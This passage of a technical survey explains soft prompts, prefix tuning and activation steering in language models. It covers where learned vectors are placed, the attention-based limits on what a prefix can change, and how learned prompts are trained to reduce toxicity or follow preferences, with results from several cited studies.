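| RTE | 4.4 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| BoolQ | 4.3 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

For single texts, the differences shrank with more training examples and almost disappeared on T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, but for pairs of texts they persisted. The numbers probably overstate the effect of position, because the best and worst of several noisy averages will differ even if position has no effect, and this gap tends to be larger with seven arrangements than with three. On RTE with 16 examples, the best arrangement reached only 52 to 53 percent, which is close to guessing.

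The best arrangement depended on the model, the task and the number of examples. With 128 examples, T5-XL did best on RTE with the vectors in front, while T5-Large did best with them at the end. On BoolQ, both models did best with vectors in all three places, and for T5-XL this beat the usual position in front by 5.4 points.

That result is a reason to let training choose the position, as *Position Really Matters* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does. The method splits a soft prompt of 20 vectors into a part before the input and a part after it, and learns the dividing point together with the vectors. Learning one division per task adds only about 20 parameters, while learning one per input takes a small extra network. On five SuperGLUE tasks, T5-Large gained about 5 points over a fixed position with a division learned per task and about 7 with one learned per input. Smaller models gained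 less.

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to put vectors on both sides. In that arrangement, the attention output for an input token is a weighted mix of what it takes from the vectors before it, the vectors after it and the input itself:

$$o = \beta_1\, o_{\text{before}} + \beta_2\, o_{\text{after}} + (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)\, o_{\text{input}}$$

They argue that the second term can add information that the first one misses. This could be true only in models with an encoder like T5's, because in a left-to-right model the causal mask sets $\beta_2$ to zero for every input token. The T5 experiments are therefore weak evidence about placement in models such as Llama or Qwen.

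#### A test with a left-to-right model

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, comes closer to current practice. It uses a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text and generates its answer from left to right. The task is to locate objects in unusual pictures, such as aerial photographs or images of industrial defects, after training on ten labelled examples. The researchers trained one to three vectors at the input embeddings and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects in the right places.

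Across nine datasets, the model without trained vectors averaged 8.9. Vectors before the image and the text raised this to 9.6, vectors after both to 9.2, and vectors between the image and the text to 12.4. The researchers' explanation is that vectors in the middle attend to the whole image and every text token attends to them, whereas a prefix or a suffix has only one of these advantages. But when the text came before the image, vectors between them averaged only 8.7.

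Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs with other random seeds varied by 20 to 28 percent. The difference between prefix and suffix is therefore negligible. The middle position's lead is more credible because that position scored highest on six of the eight datasets where the model could find anything, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives averages of 10.0 for the middle position and 8.4 for the prefix.

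These studies don't support a general preference for placing the vectors before or after the input. In the 2021 study, the prefix scored about two BLEU points higher on one task. In the later studies, the best position varied by task, so a developer who has time should try several.

### A suffix that imitates a steering vector

All the suffixes above were trained on examples of correct answers. Akar trained one without such examples, using activation steering as the teacher. The goal was to make the model answer English questions in German.

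The first step was to build a steering vector at each of four layers from pairs of German and English questions and answers. The next step was to create a target. Akar ran an ordinary English question through the model, added the steering vector at the template tokens between the question and the answer, and recorded the resulting hidden states $t_{\ell,p}$ for each layer $\ell$ and template position *p*. Then came the suffix, 20 trained input embeddings placed directly after the question. With the steering vector switched off, gradient descent adjusted the suffix for 150 steps to bring the hidden states $a_{\ell,p}$ at the same positions as close as possible to the target:

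$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2$$

Akar tested two small models on 30 questions, with the steering vector at normal and double strength. The table also includes the version of the method that searches for 20 real tokens instead of training free vectors. An answer counted as a success if language-detection software classified it as German and it wasn't just repetition.

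| Model and strength of the target | Soft suffix | Suffix of real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, normal | 96.67% | 53.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, double | 93.33% | 86.67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, normal | 93.33% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, double | 70.00% | 96.67% |

With 30 questions, each answer counts for 3.3 points, so at double strength Gemma's drop comes from one answer and Qwen's from seven. Akar traces Qwen's drop to empty outputs and suspects that the doubled vector pushed the hidden states to values so extreme that the model could no longer produce text.

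The results for real tokens fit this explanation, since they improved at double strength on both models. Real tokens can't match a target as closely as free vectors can, so a stronger target probably made up for the shortfall. The soft suffix could fully match even an excessive target. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the target is bad.

In the basic version of the method, every question gets its own suffix, and the soft suffix changes only the type of token. High success rates therefore show that almost every question has a suffix that works, but not that one suffix works for all of them. Akar tested shared suffixes made of real tokens. These suffixes, trained on 20 questions, produced German answers to 73 percent of 30 new questions on Gemma, 80 percent on Qwen and 97 percent on Llama-3.2-3B. The success rates also don't measure whether the answers are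 correct, and most experiments used a single random seed.

A soft suffix can't easily be turned into text. When Akar replaced each trained vector with the nearest real token, the resulting string produced no German answers.

The thesis also compares placing real tokens before and after the question on Gemma. Tokens before the question produced German answers in 17 percent of cases at normal strength and 60 percent at double strength, compared with 53 and 87 percent for tokens after it. Li and Liang found the opposite, but on a different task. To describe a restaurant from a table, the model has to extract the right facts from the input, and a prefix can influence how it does so. Answering in German doesn't require the model to encode the question differently. The loss also measures hidden states only at the template tokens, which come immediately after the suffix, so the set-up may favour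 the suffix.

### Steering only the first or last tokens of the prompt

Activation steering offers another way to test the effect of location. Most versions add the steering vector at every position in the prompt and the answer. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, add it at one layer and only to a few prompt tokens. The altered hidden states change the keys and values cached in later layers, which the answer tokens attend to. This works much like a short prefix or suffix, except that it modifies existing positions instead of adding new ones. Training adjusts only the vector and its strength.

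*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) points out that the first and last tokens of a chat model's prompt are mostly template markers, which are the same in every conversation. The last tokens come after the user's text, so a change at their positions, like a suffix, does not alter that text's hidden states.

Bao and colleagues compared locations on tasks from AxBench, a benchmark in which the steered model must include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model grades how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade lowers it sharply.

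| Where the vector acts | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position, including the answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four tokens | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Steering four tokens matched or beat steering at every position, provided that the four included both ends of the prompt. Steering the last four tokens worked better than steering the first four on all three models, but when only two tokens were steered, the first two scored higher than the last two on Gemma2-9B (0.78 to 0.71). Steering the whole prompt produced the highest grades for including the concept but damaged the rest of the answer. The scores are the best from a range of training settings, on ten concepts per model, so small differences between rows may be due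 to chance.

Steering fewer positions also did less damage to other skills. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B answered 97 percent correctly on a short version of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With vectors trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it scored 79 percent when the vectors acted on four prompt tokens and 7 percent when they acted at every position. With a written instruction to include the concept instead, it scored 93 percent.

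The prompts in the location test averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a fifth to a third of the text. On the math problems, where prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, the overall steering score on Gemma2-9B was 0.58 with four steered tokens and 0.75 with the vector at every position. On Qwen2.5-32B, steering four tokens still did better, scoring 1.08 against 0.90. Bao and colleagues conclude that steering a few tokens stays effective in longer contexts only on large or capable models, but having only three models from two families makes it hard to separate the effect of size from other differences.

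## What learned vectors in the context can and cannot change

A trained vector in the context affects the rest of the text only through attention. The attention formula shows how this limits the vector's effect within a single layer.

### One added vector in one attention head

Consider one head at position *i*. It gives each real token *j* a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, and the token's attention weight is $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the sum of $e^{s_{il}}$ over all real tokens *l*. Now add one position with a trained key $k_0$ and a trained value $v_0$. Its score $s_{i0}$ adds one term to the denominator and leaves the other scores unchanged. The added position's share of the attention is

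$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{Z_i + e^{s_{i0}}}$$

The weight of every real token shrinks by the same factor, from $\alpha_{ij}$ to $(1-a_i)\,\alpha_{ij}$. If $o_i$ is the head's old output, the new one is

$$\tilde{o}_i = (1-a_i)\, o_i + a_i\, v_0$$

Suppose the head gives two real tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the added vector takes half the attention, so that *a* = 0.5, these weights become 0.4 and 0.1, and the first token still gets four times as much as the second. If the two tokens' values are the numbers 10 and 0, the old output is 8, and an added value of 20 changes it to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 14. No choice of key and value for the added vector can make this head attend more to the second token than to the first. Fine-tuning can reverse their order because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

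*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this result and checks it on the first layer of LLaMA. The input can change how far the output moves, since $a_i$ depends on the query, but the output always moves toward the same point $v_0$. With several added positions, that point becomes a weighted average of their values, so a longer prefix could push different inputs in different directions. In the LLaMA tests, however, the split of attention among the prefix positions barely changed between inputs.

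Petrov and colleagues suspect that attracting attention and setting the direction place conflicting demands on each trained vector. In their version of prefix tuning, the model computes both the key and the value from the same trained vector. Li and Liang's original method trains keys and values separately, which should reduce the conflict.

The derivation holds for any added position with a fixed key and value, including a suffix trained at every layer. It doesn't cover a suffix trained at the input embeddings, whose keys and values vary with the input.

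### Bringing out skills and teaching new ones

Petrov and colleagues argue from this limit that a prefix can select or combine skills the model already has, but cannot easily teach it a task that needs a new attention pattern. They wrote in the first version of the paper that prefixes "cannot" learn such tasks, but changed this to "may not be able to" in the version published in 2024. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the proof covers one attention layer whose input stays the same, and the broader claim rests on experiments with very small transformers.

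These models worked on short sequences of digits. One learned only to sort them in ascending order. The others learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. The four tasks were equally frequent in training, with no indication of which one was wanted. The table shows how often the models' answers were completely correct after Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix for a target task.

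| Tasks in pretraining | Layers | Target task | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | 1 | Descending sort | 0% |
| All four | 1 | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| All four | 40 | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% |
| All four | 40 | Count how often each digit occurs | 1% |
| All four | 4 | Count how often each digit occurs | 0% |

Full fine-tuning taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy. The attention patterns show that the prefix failed because the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and still did so with the prefix in place. The one-layer model trained on all four tasks had separate heads for small digits first, large digits first and digits in order, so a prefix only had to make the later computation use the right head's output.

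A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve the counting task exactly, so the task isn't inherently hard. On the four-layer model, a LoRA with as many trained parameters as a 12-position prefix reached 92 percent, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the prefix's failure. Training could still explain part of it, because gradient descent might miss a prefix that works, but the high scores on the other tasks make this less likely.

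### How later layers loosen the limit

The fixed ratio applies only within the layer where the vector is added. The changed output feeds into the next layer, where it can alter the scores between real tokens. To show this, Petrov and colleagues connect two attention layers directly, leaving out the feed-forward block and other components between them. In the second layer, the score between positions *i* and *j* is $o_i^\top H o_j$, apart from a constant factor, where *H* combines the query and key matrices. A prefix position in the first layer changes it to

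$$(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,o_i^\top H o_j + (1-a_i)a_j\,o_i^\top H v_0 + a_i(1-a_j)\,v_0^\top H o_j + a_i a_j\,v_0^\top H v_0$$

Here $v_0$ is the value that the prefix added in the first layer. The third term depends on the content of token *j*, so it can raise the score of one real token relative to another. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a score difference of 1.39. If this term adds 1.39 to the second token's score and nothing else changes, the two tokens get equal weight.

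The first term, which compares the contents of the two tokens, still uses the original *H* and only gets smaller. So in this simplified setting, a prefix could, for example, make the second layer attend more to negations in general, but couldn't give it a new rule for matching pairs of tokens. Counting repeated digits requires such a rule, because the model has to find other copies of the same digit. Fine-tuning can create the rule by changing *H*.

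Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limit applies to large pretrained models, which have dozens of layers with feed-forward blocks in between. Some theoretical results are more favourable to trained vectors. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained input vector stores the desired answer to every possible one-token question. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset and that specially designed transformers with prompts can approximate broad classes of functions.

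What a prefix can do therefore depends on the frozen weights, and ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce a lookup table for a prefix to fill. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a single-layer transformer whose fixed weights meet mild assumptions, there is a dataset of just two examples that prompt tuning can't make the model memorise. The examples share a token, and the outputs at that token are too closely linked for a prompt to set them independently. The paper also extends its analysis to transformers with several layers.

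The formula for one head also implies that the more influence a prefix has, the less the output depends on the input. As *a* approaches 1, the output approaches $v_0$ for every input. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for whole transformers with written prompts. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token.

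### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain prompting through the tasks a model saw in pretraining. Their idealised model has learned to predict sequences from many tasks $\tau$. It behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which assigns a probability to each task, updates it after every token and averages the tasks' predictions:

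$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

The tokens that a prompt adds at the start serve as evidence about the task. If the target is a single task that had some probability in pretraining, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can shift almost all the probability to it. The model then predicts about as well as a predictor built for that task alone.

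For example, suppose pretraining consists of flips from coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *n* flips with *k* heads, the best prediction for the next flip is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Putting invented flips before the real ones can adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. Six invented flips with one head give a prediction of 0.25, and 100 with 20 heads give 0.206. With the longer prompt, each real flip also changes the prediction less.

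Genewein and colleagues identify two cases in which an optimal prompt may not exist. One is a task substantially different from everything in pretraining. This agrees with Petrov and colleagues' conclusion, but the criterion is hard to apply to large language models because no one knows exactly which tasks their training data contains.

The other case is a mixture of familiar tasks. Suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, with a 20 or an 80 percent chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, the optimal predictor for this mixture gives heads a probability of 0.8, whereas the pretrained predictor gives 11/12, or 0.92. To correct this, a prompt would have to rule out all other coins while keeping both of these possible. No series of flips can do that, because equal numbers of heads and tails suggest a fair coin and any other ratio favours one of the two coins over the other.

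This limit comes from what the model learned in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor could be prompted into any mixture if its training sequences had started with a program describing that mixture. They call this construction artificial, but a written instruction to a chat model has a somewhat similar role. The coin result may therefore not carry over to tasks that people can describe in words.

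### Soft prompts in trained and untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues tested this account on a transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips from random coins and then tuned them on sequences of 50 flips, running each method ten times.

For the single 20 percent coin, six trained input embeddings made both networks predict optimally, but none of the 64 possible prompts of six real flips did. A trained embedding can put the network into an internal state that no short sequence of flips would produce, so it isn't limited to the evidence six flips can provide.

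For the two-coin mixture, trained embeddings improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal, even with 25 embeddings. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the transformer. The theory strictly covers only prompts made of real tokens, but trained vectors failed on the same task.

Surprisingly, six trained embeddings brought the predictions of a transformer with random weights close to optimal on both the two-coin mixture and the random coins, although the predictions got rapidly worse after the 50 flips used in tuning. The LSTM hardly improved. Genewein and colleagues conclude that an untrained transformer already contains useful procedures that a soft prompt can activate. This is plausibly because an untrained attention head roughly averages the flips so far, and predicting a coin takes little more than this average.

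Language tasks require much more, and *Probing via Prompting* reports that prefix tuning on a GPT-2 with random weights did barely better than always giving the most common answer. A prefix can therefore bring out simple computations that an architecture performs without training, but there is no sign that it can bring out knowledge of language from an untrained model.

### Changing an existing token instead of adding one

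Activation steering changes the hidden states of tokens already in the context. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 4 October 2026) shows when this can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token.

Suppose a prompt token *p* follows the last input token *t*. For a later position with query *q*, let $w_t$ and $w_p$ be the two tokens' attention weights before softmax normalization. A changed token *t* can replace the pair if its weight is $w_t + w_p$ and its value is the weighted average of the two original values. For example, if *t* has weight 3 and value 2 and *p* has weight 1 and value 10, the changed token needs weight 4 and value 4. The pair and the changed token each add 4 to the denominator of the attention formula and 16 to the numerator, so the output is the same.

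Setting the weight and the value independently requires a direction *z* that changes the key's score but not the value. Formally, the condition is that $W_V z = 0$ and $q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that turn hidden states into keys and values. The vector to add to the hidden state of *t* is then

$$r = \frac{w_p}{w_t + w_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first part produces the right value, and the number *c* adjusts the weight. The condition is easy to meet for a single head because, if hidden states have 4,096 numbers and values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

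The same *r* works for other queries as long as they differ from *q* only in directions perpendicular to $W_K r$ and to $\Delta k$, the difference between the keys of *p* and *t*. For all others, Zhu and Zhu bound the error:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}} - o_{\text{prompt}} \rVert \le \min\left\{ D,\ \frac{D\,(2\lVert \Delta k \rVert + \lVert W_K r \rVert)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\;\rho \right\}$$

Here *D* is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and $\rho$ is the distance from the query to the nearest query for which the match is exact. The error therefore grows at most in proportion to $\rho$ and can't exceed *D*. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error grew with $\rho$. It also tended to be larger when the prompt had more tokens or the steering vector acted on more positions.

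The proof compares one head in one layer and holds all other hidden states fixed. In a running model, a change in one layer alters the queries, keys and values in later layers, so the result doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent across the whole model. Even within one layer, the heads may require different vectors. The vector *r* also depends on the prompt and input. Ordinary steering vectors are averages over many examples and only partly align with *r*.

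### Prefix Steering

Because of the theorem, Zhu and Zhu suspected that steering, like a prompt, might not need to continue throughout the answer. They tested this with Prefix Steering, which applies an ordinary steering vector at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four, and then stops. Unlike prefix tuning, it adds no positions to the context.

The tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a math problem. The measure of general capability was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for the first three tasks and accuracy on the math problems for the other two.

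Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, with less damage to capability. Bao and colleagues likewise found that steering four prompt tokens harmed math scores much less than steering every position. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens changed behaviour more than steering one but generally preserved less capability. Increasing the strength partly made up for steering fewer tokens, but when the vector acted on the whole answer, more strength made the model only slightly safer and much less capable.

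Written prompting remained competitive with steering. It did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, so the plain-text instruction has to overcome that tendency.

The two formatting tasks also show that the effect can last through a long stretch of unsteered reasoning to the final answer. The early change may persist in the stored keys and values, or it may alter the first words, which then influence the rest. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

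In their safety tests, Zhu and Zhu scored refusals only on harmful requests, so a model that also refused harmless ones would score just as well. They chose steering strengths that kept at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's capability score on a small tuning set, which still allows a noticeable loss.

### What this predicts for behaviour

If these accounts hold for large models, a trained vector should bring out an existing trait more easily than it can supply a missing skill. Toxicity should be relatively easy to reduce, because web training text also includes plenty of polite writing. A prefix could lead a model to give a correct answer instead of a popular falsehood if the model can produce both, but a general "be truthful" prefix can't supply a fact the model never learned.

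However, facts are easier to add than skills. A document in the context gives a model new facts, and *Cartridges* does the same with a key-value cache trained for each document. The model can already find information in its context, so the trained vectors only have to supply the content.

The most direct evidence for the prediction comes from the digit and coin experiments, where the researchers knew exactly what each network had learned. Results from larger models are consistent with the prediction but don't test it well. For instance, Akar's suffixes made models answer in German, which they could already write. A proper test would compare a prefix with a LoRA of the same size, using a large model with known training data and a skill absent from that data. Petrov and colleagues suggest translation into a language the model has never seen, and predict that even many examples in the prompt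 would not be enough.

They also conclude that if prompts can only bring out abilities a model already has, then a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to behave harmfully shows that the training hid the harmful behaviour without removing it. A prefix that makes a model safer also only hides the unwanted behaviour, which remains in the frozen weights and returns when someone runs the model without the prefix.

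## Training learned prompts for safer and more truthful behaviour

If a learned prompt mainly brings out behaviour that the frozen model can already produce, the training loss determines which behaviour that is. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) trained two soft prompts for positive sentiment on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). Both prompts came before the text and were trained on the same film reviews, and they differed mainly in their loss. When a text opened negatively, one prompt led to a positive continuation 41 percent of the time and the other 65 percent.

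### Likelihood of good examples

The simplest approach is to collect texts with the desired trait and train the soft prompt to make them more probable, using the negative log-probability loss from ordinary prefix tuning. The weaker of the two prompts was trained this way. Given neutral openings from web pages, it produced positive continuations 78 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its output contained words typical of film reviews. So did 57 percent of the output from a prompt trained for negative sentiment. The loss doesn't distinguish between sentiment and subject, because learning either one makes the training reviews more probable.

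For toxicity, Zhang and Song trained a prompt in the same way on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments. On 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, its output had an average toxicity of 0.108, which was worse than most of the other methods they tested. They attribute this to the prompt never having learned from toxic text. (This is an average over all continuations, so it isn't comparable with average maximum toxicity.)

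If every training example has a label, the developer can train a separate prefix for each label without changing the loss. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (Clive, Cao and Rei, 2021) combines a shared prefix for the task with a second prefix that depends on the example's label, such as the subject of a data table or the section of a newspaper. On the WebNLG tables, subject labels raised the score of a frozen T5-large from 61.7 to 61.9 BLEU. On DART, labels for the source of each example raised it from 51.2 to about 52.0.

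These gains are small, and Clive and colleagues used the labels to improve task performance rather than safety. A developer could use the same design with labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". All the prefixes would still need to share the temporary networks that generate them during training, because Clive and colleagues found that training became unstable when each label had its own.

### Contrast between good and bad examples

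Separate prefixes for good and bad text can still learn the same irrelevant features. To prevent this, a developer can train them together and compare them. Qian and colleagues proposed contrastive prefixes of this kind in 2022. One common way to write such a contrast, for a good example *x*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid P_{\text{good}})}{p_\theta(x \mid P_{\text{good}}) + p_\theta(x \mid P_{\text{bad}})}$$

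Here $p_\theta(x \mid P)$ is the probability that the frozen model, with weights $\theta$, gives the text $x$ when prefix $P$ is attached. If a positive review is three times as probable with the good prefix as with the bad one, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Making film vocabulary twice as probable with both prefixes leaves the fraction at 0.75, so this term rewards only differences between the prefixes. A developer would normally add it to the likelihood loss, because it doesn't keep the text fluent on its own.

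*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) compares ordinary and contrastive prefix tuning on GPT-2 medium. The unmodified model scored 52.9 out of 100 for how well its output matched the wanted sentiment, compared with 71.9 for ordinary prefixes and 78.7 for contrastive ones. Perplexity hardly changed, at 21.8 for ordinary prefixes and 23.1 for contrastive ones. The paper's own method, which aims to keep the prefix focused on the wanted trait, scored 89.0 when combined with contrastive prefixes.

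GeDi, a method that adjusts token probabilities during generation, scored 97.3, but its text was much less fluent, with a perplexity of 127. Contrastive training therefore improves prefixes considerably, but in this test they still gave weaker control than GeDi.

### A classifier's score

DisCup, the method behind the stronger of Zhang and Song's two prompts, uses a classifier as the teacher during training. Earlier methods ran such a classifier at every step of generation, which is slow, but DisCup's finished prompt works without it.

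At each position in a training text, the frozen model proposes its most probable next tokens. The classifier, a small GPT-2 trained to recognise the wanted trait, then rates how well the text would fit that trait with each candidate *c* added. Softmax turns these ratings into weights $s_c$ that sum to one, and it turns the reversed ratings (one minus each rating) into a second set of weights $s'_c$. The loss has a term for candidates to prefer and a term for candidates to avoid, called the unlikelihood term:

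$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c s_c \log p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t}, P) \;-\; \sum_c s'_c \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t}, P)\big)$$

Suppose the text so far, $x_{<t}$, is "The soup was" and the candidates are "delicious" and "cold", with ratings of 0.9 and 0.2 for positive sentiment. Dividing the ratings by 0.5 before the softmax gives "delicious" a weight of 0.8 and "cold" a weight of 0.2 in the first term, and the second term reverses these weights. Training then makes "delicious" more probable and "cold" less so. Because the candidates come from the frozen model and not from film reviews, the prompt is unlikely to drift toward films.

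The table compares the results with two methods that act during generation. DExperts shifts the logits using two fine-tuned models, one for wanted text and one for unwanted text. FUDGE uses a classifier to choose among candidate tokens.

| Method | Positive after neutral opening | Positive after negative opening | Output with film words | Average toxicity | Perplexity in toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
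| Soft prompt, likelihood only | 78.1% | 40.9% | 69.6% | 0.108 | 27.4 |
| DisCup without unlikelihood term | 91.6% | 49.9% | 3.9% | 0.066 | 39.8 |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 65.0% | 3.2% | 0.064 | 39.8 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 3.5% | 0.086 | 49.7 |
| FUDGE | 96.9% | 56.0% | 1.8% | 0.062 | 354.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using the classifier to rate the model's own candidates. The unlikelihood term barely affected toxicity, but it added 15 points when the prompt had to work against the opening text.

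The sentiment scores may somewhat overstate DisCup's performance. The classifier that graded the output had learned from the same collection of film reviews as the classifier used to train the prompt, so the two could share mistakes. But human raters also preferred DisCup, giving it 7.8 for matching the wanted sentiment, compared with 5.3 for the likelihood prompt and 5.8 for DExperts.

DisCup took 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 for plain GPT-2 large and 2.54 for DExperts. About ten trained vectors were enough, and once the classifier was available, a thousand unlabelled training texts gave competitive results. DisCup's main drawback was less fluent text, with a perplexity of 40 compared with 27 for the likelihood-trained prompt. Considering more candidates at each step improved control but raised perplexity further.

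### Are prefixes too weak?

Shi, Cai and Yang (2024) argue in *LiFi* that prefix methods save parameters and time but control the output only weakly. Their method trains adapters, small layers inside the network, and gives each training text a graded label for how strongly it shows a trait. They tested it against DisCup on GPT-2 medium. After neutral openings, a classifier rated DisCup's output 83 percent likely to be positive, on average, compared with 91 percent for DExperts and 99 percent for LiFi.

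Shi and colleagues developed LiFi, the rival method, so they have an interest in this result. LiFi can also learn from large amounts of unlabelled text scored by its classifier, so the gap may not be due entirely to where the learned numbers attach.

Prefixes ranked higher in a later test. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve published systems on the same four sets of openings, with three random seeds, and averaged the results of three classifiers. Most systems did worse than originally reported. On sentiment, Prior CTG, which draws its prefixes from a learned space of traits, came first with 92.6 percent, followed by DisCup with 91.5 and GeDi with 91.2. The study didn't include LiFi.

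The exact order means little. When Lorandi and Belz took a majority vote of the classifiers instead of the average, GeDi led with 97.4 percent, while DExperts scored only 50 percent, about chance level, despite doing well in both earlier comparisons. They ran each system's published code with its default settings, which may not have suited every system. Still, two methods built on prefixes rank with the best, so it is hard to argue that prefixes are inherently weak. That criticism better fits prefixes trained only on the likelihood of good examples.

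In the same test, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 90.7 percent when asked in plain words for text with a given sentiment. DisCup scored slightly higher with a model about ninety times smaller, but anyone who already runs a large chat model could get nearly the same control with written instructions.

### Preference pairs

Classifiers work well for sentiment and toxicity because a short text usually shows them clearly. Helpfulness is harder to capture with a label, so developers often collect preference pairs instead. Each pair consists of two answers to the same request and a record of which one people preferred.

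MEET, the method in Xue, Wang and Ji (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, starts by training one soft prompt on the preferred answers $y_w$ and another on the rejected answers $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(P_w, P_l) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \big[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x, P_w) + \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, P_l)\big]$$

Only $P_w$ is attached when the model is in use. A variant replaces the two soft prompts with two LoRAs. The data consists of pairs of answers, but the loss never compares the two answers in a pair. Each prompt appears in only one of the loss's two terms, so the rejected answers have no effect on $P_w$ while the model's weights are frozen. MEET therefore has a second step that unfreezes the whole model and fine-tunes it together with the prompts.

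Xue and colleagues tested MEET on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, using conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and summaries of Reddit posts. The main baseline, Chain-of-Hindsight, fine-tunes all the weights and uses fixed phrases such as "A good conversation is" instead of trained prompts. They compared the two methods' answers using a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The table shows how often MEET won and lost against the baseline, with soft prompts of 50 vectors and LoRAs of rank 4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

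| Version of MEET | Conversations: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, frozen model | 32.0% / 37.8% | 42.1% / 42.8% |
| LoRA, frozen model | 34.8% / 32.4% | 46.7% / 44.2% |
| Soft prompt, then fine-tuning | 33.8% / 30.3% | 43.2% / 37.5% |
| LoRA, then fine-tuning | 44.0% / 30.8% | 49.3% / 42.3% |

Only the first two rows are relevant to steering a frozen model. The soft prompt lost slightly to a model with all 1.3 billion weights updated, so its close result on summaries is respectable. LoRA did better than the soft prompt in every comparison. A very short prompt could fail badly. With a single vector, MEET lost 88 percent of the comparisons on summaries, even after fine-tuning.

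A loss can also compare the two answers directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for fine-tuning on preference pairs. DPO normally compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting state. For a soft prompt, the model without the prompt could serve as that copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(P) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x, P)}{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x, P)}{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

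Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the prompt raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one, so the same prompt is trained on both answers. MEET's experiments compare the complete two-step method with ordinary DPO and don't test this option. The soft-prompt version of the two-step method did worse than DPO on conversations, where it won 42 percent of comparisons and lost 47 percent, but better on summaries, where DPO's outputs tended to be too long.

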